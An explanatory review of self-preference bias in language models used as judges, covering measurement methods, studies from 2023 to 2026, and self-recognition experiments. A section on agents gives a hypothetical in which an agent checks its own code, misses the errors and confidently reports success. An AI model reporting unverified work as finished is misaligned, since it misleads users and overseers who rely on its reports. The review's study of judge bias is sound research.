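# Self-preference bias when language models evaluate their own outputs

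## What does it mean for a language model to prefer its own output?

Self-preference bias is the tendency of a large language model to judge its own output more favourably than output from other models or from people. (A large language model is a program that learns from huge amounts of text to produce likely continuations; ChatGPT and Claude run on such models.) The bias matters because models now do a lot of judging. To find out whether a new assistant answers better than the old one, a developer could pay people to read thousands of answers or prompt a language model to evaluate them in minutes. A language model used this way is called a judge, and it has often written some of the answers it evaluates.

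Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) ran an early systematic test of language models as judges in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They collected answers from six models to 80 two-turn questions on subjects including writing, maths and coding, then compared the verdicts of OpenAI's GPT-4 with the votes of 58 people, mostly graduate students. Excluding ties and inconsistent verdicts, GPT-4 agreed with the people 85% of the time on the first turn, and the people agreed with one another 81% of the time. With ties and inconsistent verdicts included, the figures are 66% and 63%. These results suggest that a model judge is a fair substitute for a human one.

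### Three ways to ask for a verdict

In a pairwise comparison, the judge reads a question and two candidate answers, then picks the better one or declares a tie. The method is good at detecting small differences but requires many comparisons, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models, from 15 pairs for six models to 120 for sixteen.

In direct scoring, the judge gives a single answer a number, say from 1 to 5. This costs far less than comparing answers in pairs, but it can miss subtle differences between two good answers, and the scores may shift when a different judge is used.

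The third format is the rubric, a list of separate criteria, each of which the judge marks as met or not met. Criteria such as "no commas" or "passes this unit test" leave no room for taste, but criteria about tone leave some. HealthBench, a test for medical chat assistants, includes criteria about tone among its 48,562 criteria across 5,000 cases. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) note in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* that developers increasingly use rubrics both for benchmarks and for reinforcement learning, where the marks guide the training of the next model.

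Giving a judge a worked solution to compare against can also reduce its errors. On a small set of maths problems, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials with the ordinary prompt. When they first had GPT-4 solve the problem separately and then added its solution to the judging prompt, the failures fell to 3 of 20. The model could solve at least some of these problems, but the wrong answer in the prompt misled it.

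### From answer tokens to a preference score

A judge's bare verdict, "answer 1", throws away information. Language models write in tokens, units about the size of a short word, and before each one the model assigns a probability to every token it could produce. Suppose the prompt asks for a reply of "1" or "2", the judge's own text is number 1, and the model puts 0.60 on "1", 0.15 on "2" and the rest on irrelevant tokens. Dropping the irrelevant ones and rescaling gives

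0.60 / (0.60 + 0.15) = 0.80

as the strength of the judge's preference for its own text. A score of 0.5 means no preference. A score of 0.51 and a score of 0.99 produce the same verdict, and only the probabilities tell them apart. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) measured preference in this way in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*.

That 0.80 is not yet trustworthy, because many judges favour whichever answer comes first (a few favour the second). Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer the same questions twice, then asked judges to compare each pair of similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46.2%, and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, in only 23.8%; Claude-v1 chose the first answer 75% of the time. Such similar answers make this a hard test, but the problem persists with texts by different authors. When Panickssery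 and colleagues changed the order of paired news summaries, GPT-4 reversed its preference in 25% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 58%, and Llama 2, a small open model from Meta, in 89%. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) also found order sensitivity in recent judges that handle both images and text, though its size varied widely between models.

To control for position, experimenters show the judge each pair in both orders and average the scores it gives its own text. For example, a judge might give its own text 0.80 when that text comes first and 0.56 when it comes second. The preference score for the pair is then (0.80 + 0.56) / 2 = 0.68. If position has an equal effect in both orders, it raises the first score by 0.12 and lowers the second by 0.12. Testing only the first order would give 0.80 and overstate the preference. A judge influenced only by position might score its own text 0.90 in first place and 0.10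 in second, which averages to 0.50, meaning no self-preference.

Averaging the scores from both orders is one of several options. Zheng and colleagues used a stricter rule, under which an answer wins only if the judge picks it in both orders, and every other result is a tie. The pair above would still be a win, since both scores exceed 0.5. Another option is to discard every pair where the judge's choice changed with the order, but for a judge that changes its choice 89% of the time, this leaves only about 11% of the pairs.

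Probabilities help with direct scoring too. Judges tend to hand out the same whole number again and again, which produces ties between texts of different quality. Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, dealt with this by weighting each possible score by its probability:

score = p(1) × 1 + p(2) × 2 + … + p(5) × 5

If a judge assigns a probability of 0.1 to a score of 3, 0.6 to a 4 and 0.3 to a 5, its weighted average score is 4.2, whereas its most likely score is 4. GPT-4 did not expose its token probabilities at the time, so they were estimated from how often each score appeared in 20 sampled answers.

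Panickssery and colleagues compared such scores with pairwise ones by dividing the judge's score for its own text by the sum of its scores for both texts. If a judge gives its own text 4.2 and a rival's 3.8, the result is 4.2 / 8.0 = 0.525. A gap of 0.4 points may well decide a ranking, even though 0.525 looks like almost no preference next to 0.68. The largest possible value on a scale from 1 to 5 is 5/6, or about 0.83. Comparing preference scores across formats is unwise without checking how each was calculated.

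### What "self" means here

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own output over output from other models or people. Self-recognition is a model's ability to tell text it generated from text by other authors. In both terms, "self" means only that the same underlying model did the writing and the judging, not that the model has a sense of self. The two runs get different prompts and need not share any memory, and in a blind comparison nothing in the judging prompt identifies the author. A model could favour its own text without being able to recognise it. Panickssery and colleagues examined in 2024 whether self-recognition drives self-preference.

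A judge with a score of 0.68 isn't necessarily wrong, because its own text may be better, in which case 0.68 might even be too low. Checking this requires a reference label, which is an independent verdict from tests, exact answers, people or other models. Self-preference is undeserved when the judge favours its own output but the reference label marks that output as worse or incorrect.

A judge may also favour models that share its developer, architecture or training data, which is called family preference. Including many of these models in the comparison group would hide part of the judge's self-preference. Pombal and colleagues therefore exclude models from the judge's own family when they measure self-preference. For example, they do not compare how Gemma 3 27B judges its own text with how it judges text from the smaller Gemma 3 12B.

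### Where models judge their own work

Language models evaluate their own outputs most visibly in benchmarks where the judge is also one of the models being tested. In training, developers turn a judge's verdicts into a reward, or, in Anthropic's constitutional AI, have a model criticise and rewrite its own answers according to written principles. When in use, a model can also draft an answer, comment on it and then improve it. A judge that overrates its own outputs distorts a benchmark's rankings, and in training and revision the same bias changes what the model goes on to write.

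Agents, which are language models that can act through tools, are a further case. An agent opens files, runs commands, reads the results and decides what to do next. It makes a plan from a user's request and acts on it, usually over many steps, until it has something that looks finished. It then compares its work with the request, a step called self-verification. If it judges that the work doesn't meet the request, it goes back and revises; otherwise it stops and reports success. An overly strict verdict wastes a round of effort, but the agent gets another chance to check. An overly lenient verdict is a false acceptance, in which work passes the check without meeting the request, and the loop has no later step that would catch the error.

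Suppose a programming team has an open pull request, a set of proposed code changes that others review before it joins the main codebase. This one adds a button that downloads a table of invoices as a spreadsheet. A user asks an agent to limit the file to the invoices shown under the current filters and to leave the separate download for administrators unchanged. The agent finds the function that builds the file, passes it the date filter, and writes a test that filters by date. The test passes. Has the agent completed the request?

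The feature is broken because the new code ignores the page's customer filter. The code also changed the contents of the administrators' download, which uses the same function. The agent's test covers neither problem. If the agent rereads its changes, finds them sensible and stops, it will confidently report success and leave the user with a broken feature. An external check, meaning evidence about the work that the agent did not write, would settle whether the feature works. This could be an older test of the administrators' download, a few clicks on the running page with a customer selected, or a complaint from the user the next morning.

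The agent usually has no other solution to compare with its own, so its check resembles direct scoring, or rubric scoring if it first splits the request into items (date filter, customer filter, administrators' download unchanged). Results from pairwise experiments therefore may not apply to this kind of check.

### The first observations, in 2023

Several groups noticed the bias in 2023, mostly while studying something else. Zheng and colleagues called it "self-enhancement bias", a term they took from social psychology. Later work, such as *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* by Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), treats the term as a synonym for "self-preference bias". Zheng and colleagues compared each model's win rates under model judges and human judges. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher. But both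 judges also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself at all. Zheng and colleagues concluded that they could not determine from the data whether the bias existed.

In the *G-EVAL* paper, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 score news summaries by freelance writers and by GPT-3.5, for which human readers had already stated their preferences. GPT-4 gave GPT-3.5's summaries a higher average score even among the pairs where readers preferred the human version. This suggests self-preference, but the judge and the writer were different OpenAI models, so strictly the result concerns a preference for the same model family or for machine text in general. The human preferences were also an unreliable reference, because agreement between readers was only 0.07 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Liu and colleagues call the result preliminary and say one possible reason for it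 is that a model may apply the same idea of quality when it writes and when it evaluates.

In *LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators*, Liu, Moosavi and Lin (2023) examined 20 older automatic scorers built on models such as BART, T5 and GPT-2. These tools score a summary by the probability the underlying model assigns to its wording, rather than by answering a prompt about its quality. One might therefore expect a model's own phrasing to score well, and it did, most clearly when the scorer had no human-written summary for comparison. The check against human ratings used only 100 summaries from each of two collections, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge is too few for a firm conclusion.

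Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023) tested 16 models in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*. Each model compared pairs of answers to 50 questions, with aliases such as "System Star" replacing the names of the models that wrote them. GPT-4 preferred its own answers at a rate of 0.78, ChatGPT at 0.58 and the older InstructGPT at 0.28. Random choice would give 0.24 rather than about a half, which would fit a rule that an answer must win in both orders to count as preferred. When the prompt showed real model names instead of aliases, GPT-4's rate fell to 0.06, perhaps because its choices then depended more on the order of the answers.

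Koo and colleagues warned that the measure may be unfair to models such as ChatGPT, whose answers may in fact be better. They tried to rule this out by automatically scoring answers for similarity to a reference answer, and nearly all the models scored between about 0.81 and 0.86. This is weak reassurance, because a similarity score that barely separates GPT-4 from models a fraction of its size is a poor guide to which answer is better.

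Zheng and colleagues had already noted that a clean experiment is difficult because it is hard to rewrite an answer in another model's style without also changing its quality. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) rechecked earlier findings using a baseline for the judge's own competence. Only 51% of the examples remained statistically significant, though they accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference.

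## How much of the measured preference is bias, and how much is deserved?

A judge that writes better answers than its rivals should often prefer its own. If a model writes the better answer on nine questions in ten and judges accurately, it would pick its own answer nine times in ten, and its preference score would look like severe self-preference.

### Unearned credit and withheld credit

Roytburg and colleagues set out the arithmetic for separating deserved preference from bias. Let SP be the judge's average preference score for its own output over a rival's. Let Acc be the share of questions on which its own output really is better, according to the reference label. Then

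Bias = SP − Acc

A judge with an SP of 0.69 whose answers deserve to win 60% of the time has a bias of 0.09. That single number hides a good deal, because the judge can go wrong in both directions. It can vote for its own answer when that answer is worse, and it can vote against its own answer when that answer is better. So Roytburg and colleagues split SP by the reference label. LSP, for legitimate self-preference, is the judge's average preference for its own output on the questions where that output is better. ILSP, for illegitimate self-preference, is the same average on the questions where its output is worse. Since the first group makes up a share Acc of all questions,

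SP = Acc × LSP + (1 − Acc) × ILSP

and subtracting Acc from both sides gives

Bias = (1 − Acc) × ILSP − Acc × (1 − LSP)

The first term is credit the judge gives to its own worse answers, and the second is credit it withholds from its own better ones. Take Acc = 0.60, LSP = 0.85 and ILSP = 0.45. The unearned credit is 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.18, the withheld credit is 0.60 × 0.15 = 0.09, and the difference is the bias of 0.09. (SP comes out at 0.51 + 0.18 = 0.69, as it should.)

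A judge can have zero bias and still give credit to answers it should reject. If LSP drops to 0.70 and nothing else changes, the withheld credit rises to 0.18 and the bias falls to zero, but the judge still assigns 0.45 to those answers. Roytburg and colleagues therefore focus on ILSP, which is also the closest measure in these experiments to an agent's false acceptance of its own work.

A judge that chooses at random has an LSP and an ILSP of 0.5. If its own answers are better on 20% of questions, its measured bias is +0.30, and if they are better on 80%, it is −0.30, even though its choices don't depend on who wrote the answers. Random guessing therefore makes a weak writer appear biased toward its own answers and a strong writer appear biased against them. Some of the small models below judge almost at random.

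### Questions with an answer key

The most trustworthy reference labels come from tasks that a program can mark. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Wei-Lin Chen, Zhepei Wei and colleagues, 2025) used three: maths problems from MATH500, multiple-choice knowledge questions from MMLU, and short Python exercises with tests from MBPP+. The judges were 11 models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, ranging in size from 3 to 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each model judged its own answers against those of the same seven opponents, which ranged from the tiny Llama-3.2-1B to GPT-4o. Earlier studies had often changed the opponents from judge to judge, which makes preference scores hard to compare.

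The judges could declare a tie, and a tie was also recorded if a judge picked a different answer when the order of the two was swapped. To measure accuracy, Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues kept only the questions where exactly one of the two answers was correct. If both answers are right, the choice is a matter of taste, and if both are wrong, there is no right choice.

Models that were better at a task were also better judges of it, with correlations of 0.80 for maths, 0.71 for MMLU and 0.90 for code. Better models also chose their own answers more often, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.82, and most of those choices were right. When Qwen2.5-72B picked its own answer on a contested maths question, that answer was correct 96.57% of the time. For the largest Qwen and Llama models, the equivalent figures on MMLU and code were between 81% and 89%.

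This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the ratio counts only the votes a judge casts for itself. A model that is usually right will therefore score well however it votes. A judge that always picked its own answer without reading either one would have a ratio exactly equal to its Acc.

When Qwen2.5-72B judged questions where its own answer was wrong and the opponent's was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time on MATH500 and 73% of the time on MMLU, compared with 55% and 52% across all questions. Stronger models chose their own wrong answers more often than weaker ones did. This pattern was clear on maths and MMLU but less clear on code, where the large models chose their own faulty programs in roughly 50% to 75% of cases.

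So Qwen2.5-72B is seldom wrong, but when it is, it usually fails to detect the error. It may be favouring its own text, or the questions it gets wrong may also be hard for it to judge. If it misread a problem when answering, it may well misread it again when judging, and then any answer based on the same misreading will look right, whoever wrote it. The 86% figure is consistent with both explanations.

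### When other models supply the reference label

Most requests to a language model have no answer key. For such requests, *Beyond the Surface* (Zhi-Yuan Chen, Hao Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a vote by three outside models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3, on which answer is better, and calls the result a gold judgment. Its measure of bias, the DBG score, is the judge's win rate for its own answers minus the gold judges' win rate for the same answers. This is Bias in the formula above, with the outside models supplying Acc. The paper uses 500 prompts each from AlpacaEval (everyday instructions), TruthfulQA (questions that invite popular misconceptions) and a German-to-English translation set.

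The reasoning behind the score treats a judge's opinion of an answer as the answer's true quality plus a bonus for the judge's own work. If δ is the gap in quality between the judge's answer and its rival's, and b is the bonus, then the chance that the judge picks its own answer is σ(δ + b), where

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The DBG score is the average of σ(δ + b) − σ(δ). For evenly matched answers, δ is 0, and a bonus of 0.5 lifts the judge's preference from 0.50 to 0.62. If the judge's answer is much the better one, with δ = 2, the same bonus lifts the preference only from 0.88 to 0.92. One and the same bias thus appears as 12 points in a close contest and 4 in a lopsided one, so a difference in DBG score between two judges need not be a difference in bias.

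The subtraction does catch some false alarms. When Qwen2.5-72B judged its AlpacaEval answers against those of Llama-3.1-70B, it gave itself a win rate of 52.3%, which was higher than the 50.0% Llama gave it but lower than the gold judges' 54.5%. If anything, Qwen underrated its own answers. By contrast, counting only the verdicts that stayed the same when the order of the answers was changed, Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred its own answer to Llama-3.1-70B's in 96.6% of cases, compared with 88.0% for the gold judges. But more than 45% of its verdicts changed with the order, and Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues had no access to its probabilities, so they say only that it may be biased.

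Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues found less bias in larger models. When judging its own answers against Llama-3.1-70B's, Qwen2.5-0.5B had a DBG score of 41.7%, compared with 2.1% for Qwen2.5-14B. The researchers suggest that larger models judge more fairly because they follow instructions better, and they recommend large models as judges. They also found the bias in models trained only to continue text. In one comparison, the base Llama-3.1-8B scored 25.6% and its instruction-trained version 0.2%, so instruction training does not seem to be the source of the bias.

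The gold judgments are decent for averages but noisy for single cases. On 100 pairs of answers from a large and a small Llama model, human readers gave the large model 63% of the wins and the gold judges gave it 66%. On individual pairs, though, the readers and gold judges agreed only 74% of the time, and unrelated verdicts with the same win rates would agree about 54% of the time. A DBG score of 2 or 3 points, which is typical of the large models, is about the size of the 3-point gap between the human and gold win rates.

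The large scores of the small judges, at least, changed when the text changed. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both answers in the same "attractive" style, the score of the raw Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7% to 7.2%. Some bias remained for every model after the rewriting, which suggests that content matters as well as style. Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues also trained raw versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on one shared set of conversations. Judged against each other, they scored 2.1% and 1.1%, compared with 6.1% and 7.6% for the versions that Meta and Alibaba had trained on different data.

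### Comparing answers of equal quality

If reference labels are this noisy, another option is to compare a judge's answers only with rival answers of about the same quality. This avoids having to decide which answer is better, and a fair judge should have no favourite. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses this method.

Twenty models each answered 100 AlpacaEval questions. Two outside models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then scored all 2,000 answers from 0 to 10 for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. Two answers to the same question count as equal if their average scores are within 0.25 points of each other, the smallest step on the scale. The scoring cost $77.81, compared with an estimated $5,000 or more for human readers.

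Each of the 20 models next judged its own answers against equal ones, in both orders. LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, picked its own answer in both orders in 74.1% of pairs. This figure also depends on the judge's consistency, because a judge whose choice changes with the order will rarely pick the same answer twice. Yang and colleagues therefore also showed each judge pairs of equal answers by two other models, nominated one of the two beforehand, and counted how often the judge picked it in both orders. For LongCat this was 43.4%, and the difference, 0.307, is its self-preference.

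The control is useful with weak judges. Llama-3.2-3B picked its own answer twice in 0.7% of pairs and the nominated answer twice in another 0.7%, so it voted almost entirely by position. A count of wins alone would have made it look as if it very rarely preferred its own answers.

Of the 20 models, eight favoured themselves by a statistically significant margin, three showed no clear preference, and nine favoured others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the most negative result, −0.229, because it picked its own answer in 19.3% of equal pairs and a nominated rival's in 42.2%.

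GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro differed by an average of 0.54 points when scoring the same answer, more than twice the width of the band that counts as equal, so some pairs labeled equal surely weren't. Averaging the two scores helps, and human judgments give the labels some support. Three experts grouped 1,000 answers by quality, drawn from hard cases near the boundary, and their groups matched the equal and unequal labels 79.8% of the time. The main results also held when Yang and colleagues narrowed or widened the band.

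A deeper problem is that the control probably does not remove general tastes, such as a liking for long answers, although Yang and colleagues argue that it does because those tastes affect both kinds of pair. In a pair of answers by two other models, the nominated answer is as likely to be the shorter as the longer, so a taste for length cancels out of the control's average. It does not cancel out in pairs that contain the judge's own answer if the judge habitually writes at length. Subtracting the control removes the effect of verdicts that change with the order of the answers, but a judge could still score well above zero simply because it likes a certain style and writes in it.

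Yang and colleagues also tested whether each model could pick the better answer in 100 pairs whose scores differed by at least 2.5 points. Seven of the 20 models did so less than 80% of the time, and four of those did little better than chance, including the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 (55%) and Kimi-K2-Thinking (51%). These are capable models, so having to give a one-letter verdict may have caused their errors, but their bias scores mean little either way.

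### Would the judge have fallen for anyone's wrong answer?

None of these methods resolves the doubt about Qwen2.5-72B's 86%. Resolving it requires a comparison with another model's wrong answers to the same questions the judge got wrong. Roytburg and colleagues call this comparison the Evaluator Quality Baseline.

Suppose the correct answer to a maths problem is 12. GPT-4o answers 12 and the judge answers 14. Asked to choose between the two, the judge gives its own answer a probability of 0.62. Roytburg and colleagues would then replace the judge's answer with wrong answers from two other models, one at a time, keeping GPT-4o's answer as the rival. If the judge gives these substitutes 0.48 and 0.38, their average of 0.43 is how much it favours a wrong answer from another model on a problem it can't solve. Only the extra 0.19 it gives its own wrong answer counts as self-preference.

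They average the excess over all questions where the judge's answer was worse and test whether the average is reliably above zero. They applied the method to 16 models and nine datasets, rerunning the experiments of Wei-Lin Chen et al., Zhi-Yuan Chen et al. and Panickssery et al., along with one on reading comprehension.

Over 37,448 evaluation pairs, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the baseline. "Measured self-preference" here means ILSP, the preference for one's own inferior answers. The other 89.6% also appeared when the wrong answer was somebody else's. (The abstract of the paper words this differently, as though the results that stay significant covered 89.6% of the self-preference. The body and conclusion make clear that 89.6% is the part the baseline explains.)

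A separate count concerns how many tests survive. The main results list 54 combinations of a judge and a dataset. In 28 of them, or about half, the judge gave its own wrong answers significantly more than it gave the substitutes. In 21 the excess was zero or negative, and in the remaining five it was positive but too small or too uncertain to count. A selection shows how wide the range is:

| Judge | Task | Average preference for its own inferior answer | Excess over substitutes, in points | Inferior answers tested |
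|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | MMLU | 65.4% | +23.3 | 58 |
| Gemma-2-9B | AlpacaEval | 43.5% | +22.9 | 324 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MMLU | 62.0% | +19.3 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | AlpacaEval | 22.3% | +11.9 | 873 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AlpacaEval | 39.1% | +6.8 | 2,038 |
| Gemma-2-27B | MATH500 | 42.7% | +1.4 | 99 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | AlpacaEval | 49.8% | −0.2 | 1,476 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MATH500 | 21.4% | −3.8 | 50 |
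| Llama-3.2-3B | MMLU | 18.7% | −12.6 | 210 |
| GPT-4 | News summaries (CNN) | 49.2% | −17.8 | 59 |

On this evidence, the 10.4% is a poor guide to any particular judge. For Qwen2.5-32B on AlpacaEval, for example, more than half of the original figure remains. The 10.4% matches the unweighted average of the relative reductions in the 50 tests outside news summaries. If Roytburg and colleagues calculated it that way, a test with 20 wrong answers counts as much as one with 2,000, and a judge that prefers other models' errors offsets a judge that prefers its own.

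Qwen2.5-72B on MMLU is the clearest case of a bias that persists. Its 62.0% shrinks to an excess of 19.3 points, which implies that it put about 42.7% on the substitutes. The excess is the part due to its preference for its own text. Without that preference, the model would still put about 42.7% on wrong answers to questions it gets wrong. An agent that uses such a model to check its own work needs a more capable judge or an external check, because an equally capable judge with less bias would solve only part of the problem.

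Roytburg and colleagues also measured how undecided the judges were, counting a vote near 50–50 as doubt and a vote near 100–0 as conviction. A judge's average doubt about its own wrong answers correlated at 0.85 with its doubt about the answers substituted for them. This fits the idea that these votes depend more on how hard the question is than on who wrote the answer.

### How well matched are the substitutes?

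The quality of the baseline depends on how closely the substitute answers match the judge's own wrong answer. Roytburg and colleagues accept any substitute that loses to the same rival on the same question. But one wrong solution may fail only in its last line while another is nonsense from the start, and a judge may have good reason to reject the nonsense. Substitutes worse than the judge's own answer would make the judge look more self-preferring than it is, and more plausible ones would make it look less so.

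The news summaries may be a case of the second kind. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models in which Panickssery and colleagues found self-preference in 2024, favored their own losing summaries about 18 to 23 points less than the substitutes. Taken at face value, this reverses the original finding. But the substitutes for GPT-4 came from newer models, including Llama-3.1-405B and DeepSeek-V3, whose summaries might lose to the rival and still be better than GPT-4's. The labels came from GPT-5, and each test used between 59 and 173 summaries. The tests cast doubt on the 2024 result but don't show that GPT-4 undervalues its own summaries.

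There is some evidence that the matching works on average. Judges that won more often had substitutes that won more often, with a correlation of 0.85. Leaving out substitutes from the judge's own family, to guard against family preference, made little difference either. (*Who Judges Matters* (2026) studies family preference by itself, using panels of judges that never score their own output.)

The stricter checks gave less consistent results than Roytburg and colleagues suggest. In one, they kept only substitutes that gave the same wrong final answer as the judge. This controls for the possibility that the judge favours any text that reaches its own answer, whoever wrote it. Qwen2.5-72B's average excess over maths, MMLU and code fell from 12.8 to 7.9 points, while Llama-3.3-70B's rose from 4.4 to 13.5. In another check, they kept only the two models closest to the judge in overall accuracy.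 Qwen2.5-72B's excess was again 7.9 points, but Llama-3.3-70B's dropped to 2.1, and Gemma-2-27B's moved from −6.8 to +3.2. Stricter matching leaves fewer examples, so the estimates are noisier. The evidence for a persistent bias in Qwen2.5-72B looks solid, but the exact figures for individual judges seem unreliable.

On open-ended tasks, the labels that say which answer is better may be wrong. For AlpacaEval, translation and TruthfulQA, Roytburg and colleagues reused the three gold judges of Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues. These judges are models that agree with one another fairly well (0.60 to 0.68, where 0 is chance), but people might not agree with them. If a label is wrong, a judge that correctly prefers its own answer is counted as biased.

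### Do stronger models show more of it?

The baseline almost completely reverses one ranking of models by bias. In Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues' data, the smallest Qwen model had by far the largest bias. Roytburg and colleagues reused the same AlpacaEval answers and the same rival, Llama-3.1-70B. The excess over substitutes was slightly below zero for the Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, but 3.3 points at 7 billion, 9.2 at 14 billion and 11.9 at 32 billion.

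A judge that guesses can appear to favour itself. Qwen2.5-0.5B assigned an average probability of 49.8% to its own losing answers, about what guessing would produce. A guessing judge gives itself about half of the wins, so if its answers deserve to win only 8% of the time, as a tiny model's might against a large one, its DBG score is 42 points without any favouritism. A larger model is better at recognising bad answers and so assigns much less probability to its own losing ones (22.3% for the 32-billion-parameter model), but a good part of what remains depends on the answer being its own.

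On MMLU, the excess also grows with model size in all three families. For the five Qwen2.5 judges, from smallest to largest, it is 2.8, 10.3, 12.9, 17.1 and 19.3 points. It rises from −12.6 for the 3-billion-parameter Llama model to +23.3 for Llama-3.3-70B, and from −5.9 to +0.9 for Gemma. On maths, the excess does not rise steadily with size, and it is negative for all four Llama models.

Yang and colleagues make a similar claim in their introduction, that stronger models often have larger self-preference, but they found no clear correlation between the quality of a model's answers and its bias. Of the 13 models that passed their check of judging ability, six favoured themselves by more than 0.08, four favoured others by more than 0.08, and three were close to neutral. DeepSeek-V3-0324 wrote some of the best answers and had a bias of only 0.024. Capable judges can therefore be biased, but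 these results don't show that capability causes self-preference.

The two studies also differ in the answers and models they compare. Yang and colleagues look at equally good answers from models by many developers, whose training differs in more than scale. Roytburg and colleagues look at worse answers and can compare small and large models from the same family. Llama-3.3-70B appears in both studies. When AlpacaEval answers were equally good, it favoured other models by 0.151. When its own answers were wrong, it had the largest excess in the list on MMLU and none on maths. Calling such a model self-preferring, or not, is close to meaningless without naming the task and the measure.

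The judges in these four studies date from 2025 or earlier. Yang and colleagues tested the newest, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, while most of Roytburg and colleagues' judges are a generation older. Later work covers more specialised fields; *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), for example, examines medical evaluation. Results vary so much between models from the same year that there is little reason to apply the four studies' numbers to a newer judge without testing it.

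### Does it help to reason first?

If judges often choose their own wrong answers because the questions are hard, reasoning before the verdict should help. Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues tested this by comparing judges that gave a verdict straight away, judges that first wrote a short chain of reasoning, and models trained to reason at length. Judges chose their own wrong answer over a correct one most often with no reasoning and least often with long reasoning. The relative improvement was larger on maths and code than on MMLU, perhaps because reasoning is more useful for working through a problem than for correcting a misremembered fact.

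However, the long-reasoning judges were models that DeepSeek had trained further on the output of its R1 reasoning model, so the comparison changes the judge's training as well as the length of its reasoning. Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues found less benefit from such judges on open-ended prompts. One of them, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model retrained on R1's output, had a DBG score of 4.8%, against 2.6% for the ordinary Qwen2.5-32B. A gap that small may be noise in the gold judgments.

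Roytburg and colleagues reran the short-reasoning condition with five judges and their substitutes. On MMLU, reasoning before judging made four of the five judges prefer their own wrong answers more; for Qwen2.5-14B, the figure rose from 60.0% to 69.6%. But the judges' excess over their substitutes fell in all five cases, from 23.3 to 9.7 points for Llama-3.3-70B. A judge that reasons its way to the same wrong answer again may become surer of it and vote for any text that agrees. Reasoning would then reduce favouritism while increasing error.

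On maths, however, Qwen2.5-7B's excess doubled with reasoning, from 9.4 to 18.9 points, and Qwen2.5-14B's rose from −2.8 to 18.4. On code, most excesses were small with or without reasoning. These comparisons are rough because the reruns with reasoning used many more wrong answers (785 against 70 for Qwen2.5-14B on MMLU). Roytburg and colleagues conclude that reasoning first helps in some cases but is not reliable across models and subjects.

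Yang and colleagues also found that asking for an explanation before the verdict sometimes raised self-preference slightly. They had more success asking the judge to pick the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, with the overall win going to the answer that won at least three of the five. The idea is that a familiar style sways a general impression more easily than a narrow judgement about accuracy. In the four strongly self-preferring models tested, this prompt reduced the bias by an average of 31.5%, and the judges could still tell good answers from bad ones about as well as before. Much of that average comes from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose bias fell by 69.9%, and the other three improved far less. Yang and colleagues did not try the prompt on judges that favour other models' answers, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it is unknown whether it would bring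 them closer to neutral or push them further away.

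## Can models recognise text they wrote?

Researchers have tested self-recognition in three ways. In the pair test, a model gets two texts, one of them its own, and picks the one it wrote. In the yes/no test, it gets a single text and answers whether it wrote it. In the naming test, it gets a single text and picks the author from a list of models. A model can do fairly well on the pair test and fail the other two, so whether models can recognise their own text depends on the test.

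### Picking one's own text from a pair

In a 2024 experiment, Panickssery and colleagues showed GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model two summaries of the same news article and asked each model which one it had written. The other summary came from a person or one of the other two models. GPT-4 was right 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were close to chance. On the study's two collections of articles, GPT-3.5 gave its own summary an average probability of 0.54 and 0.48, and Llama 2 gave its own about 0.51 on both.

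Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 all found human-written summaries the easiest to tell from their own. Llama 2 could not distinguish its summaries from those of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and GPT-3.5 struggled to distinguish its own from GPT-4's. Despite Llama 2's small size, GPT-4 found its summaries no easier to rule out than GPT-3.5's.

The order of the summaries also affected the models' answers. On the CNN articles, GPT-4 picked its own summary in both orders for 59.5% of pairs and the other summary in both orders for 2.2%. Its choice changed with the order for the remaining 38.3%. When GPT-4 gave a consistent answer, it was therefore right about 96% of the time, compared with 78% on the other collection, which has one-sentence summaries. Llama 2's answer changed with the order for every CNN pair.

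Panickssery and colleagues then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on the pair test, using summaries of 500 articles, to see whether self-preference would change along with recognition. They report that both models passed 90% accuracy, but their detailed scores support this only for GPT-3.5, which reached 0.90 and 0.96 on the kind of article it had trained on and about 0.75 on the other kind. Llama 2's best score after 500 articles was 0.79. The training shows that a summary contains enough traces of its author for a model to learn to spot them, but not that an untrained judge uses those traces.

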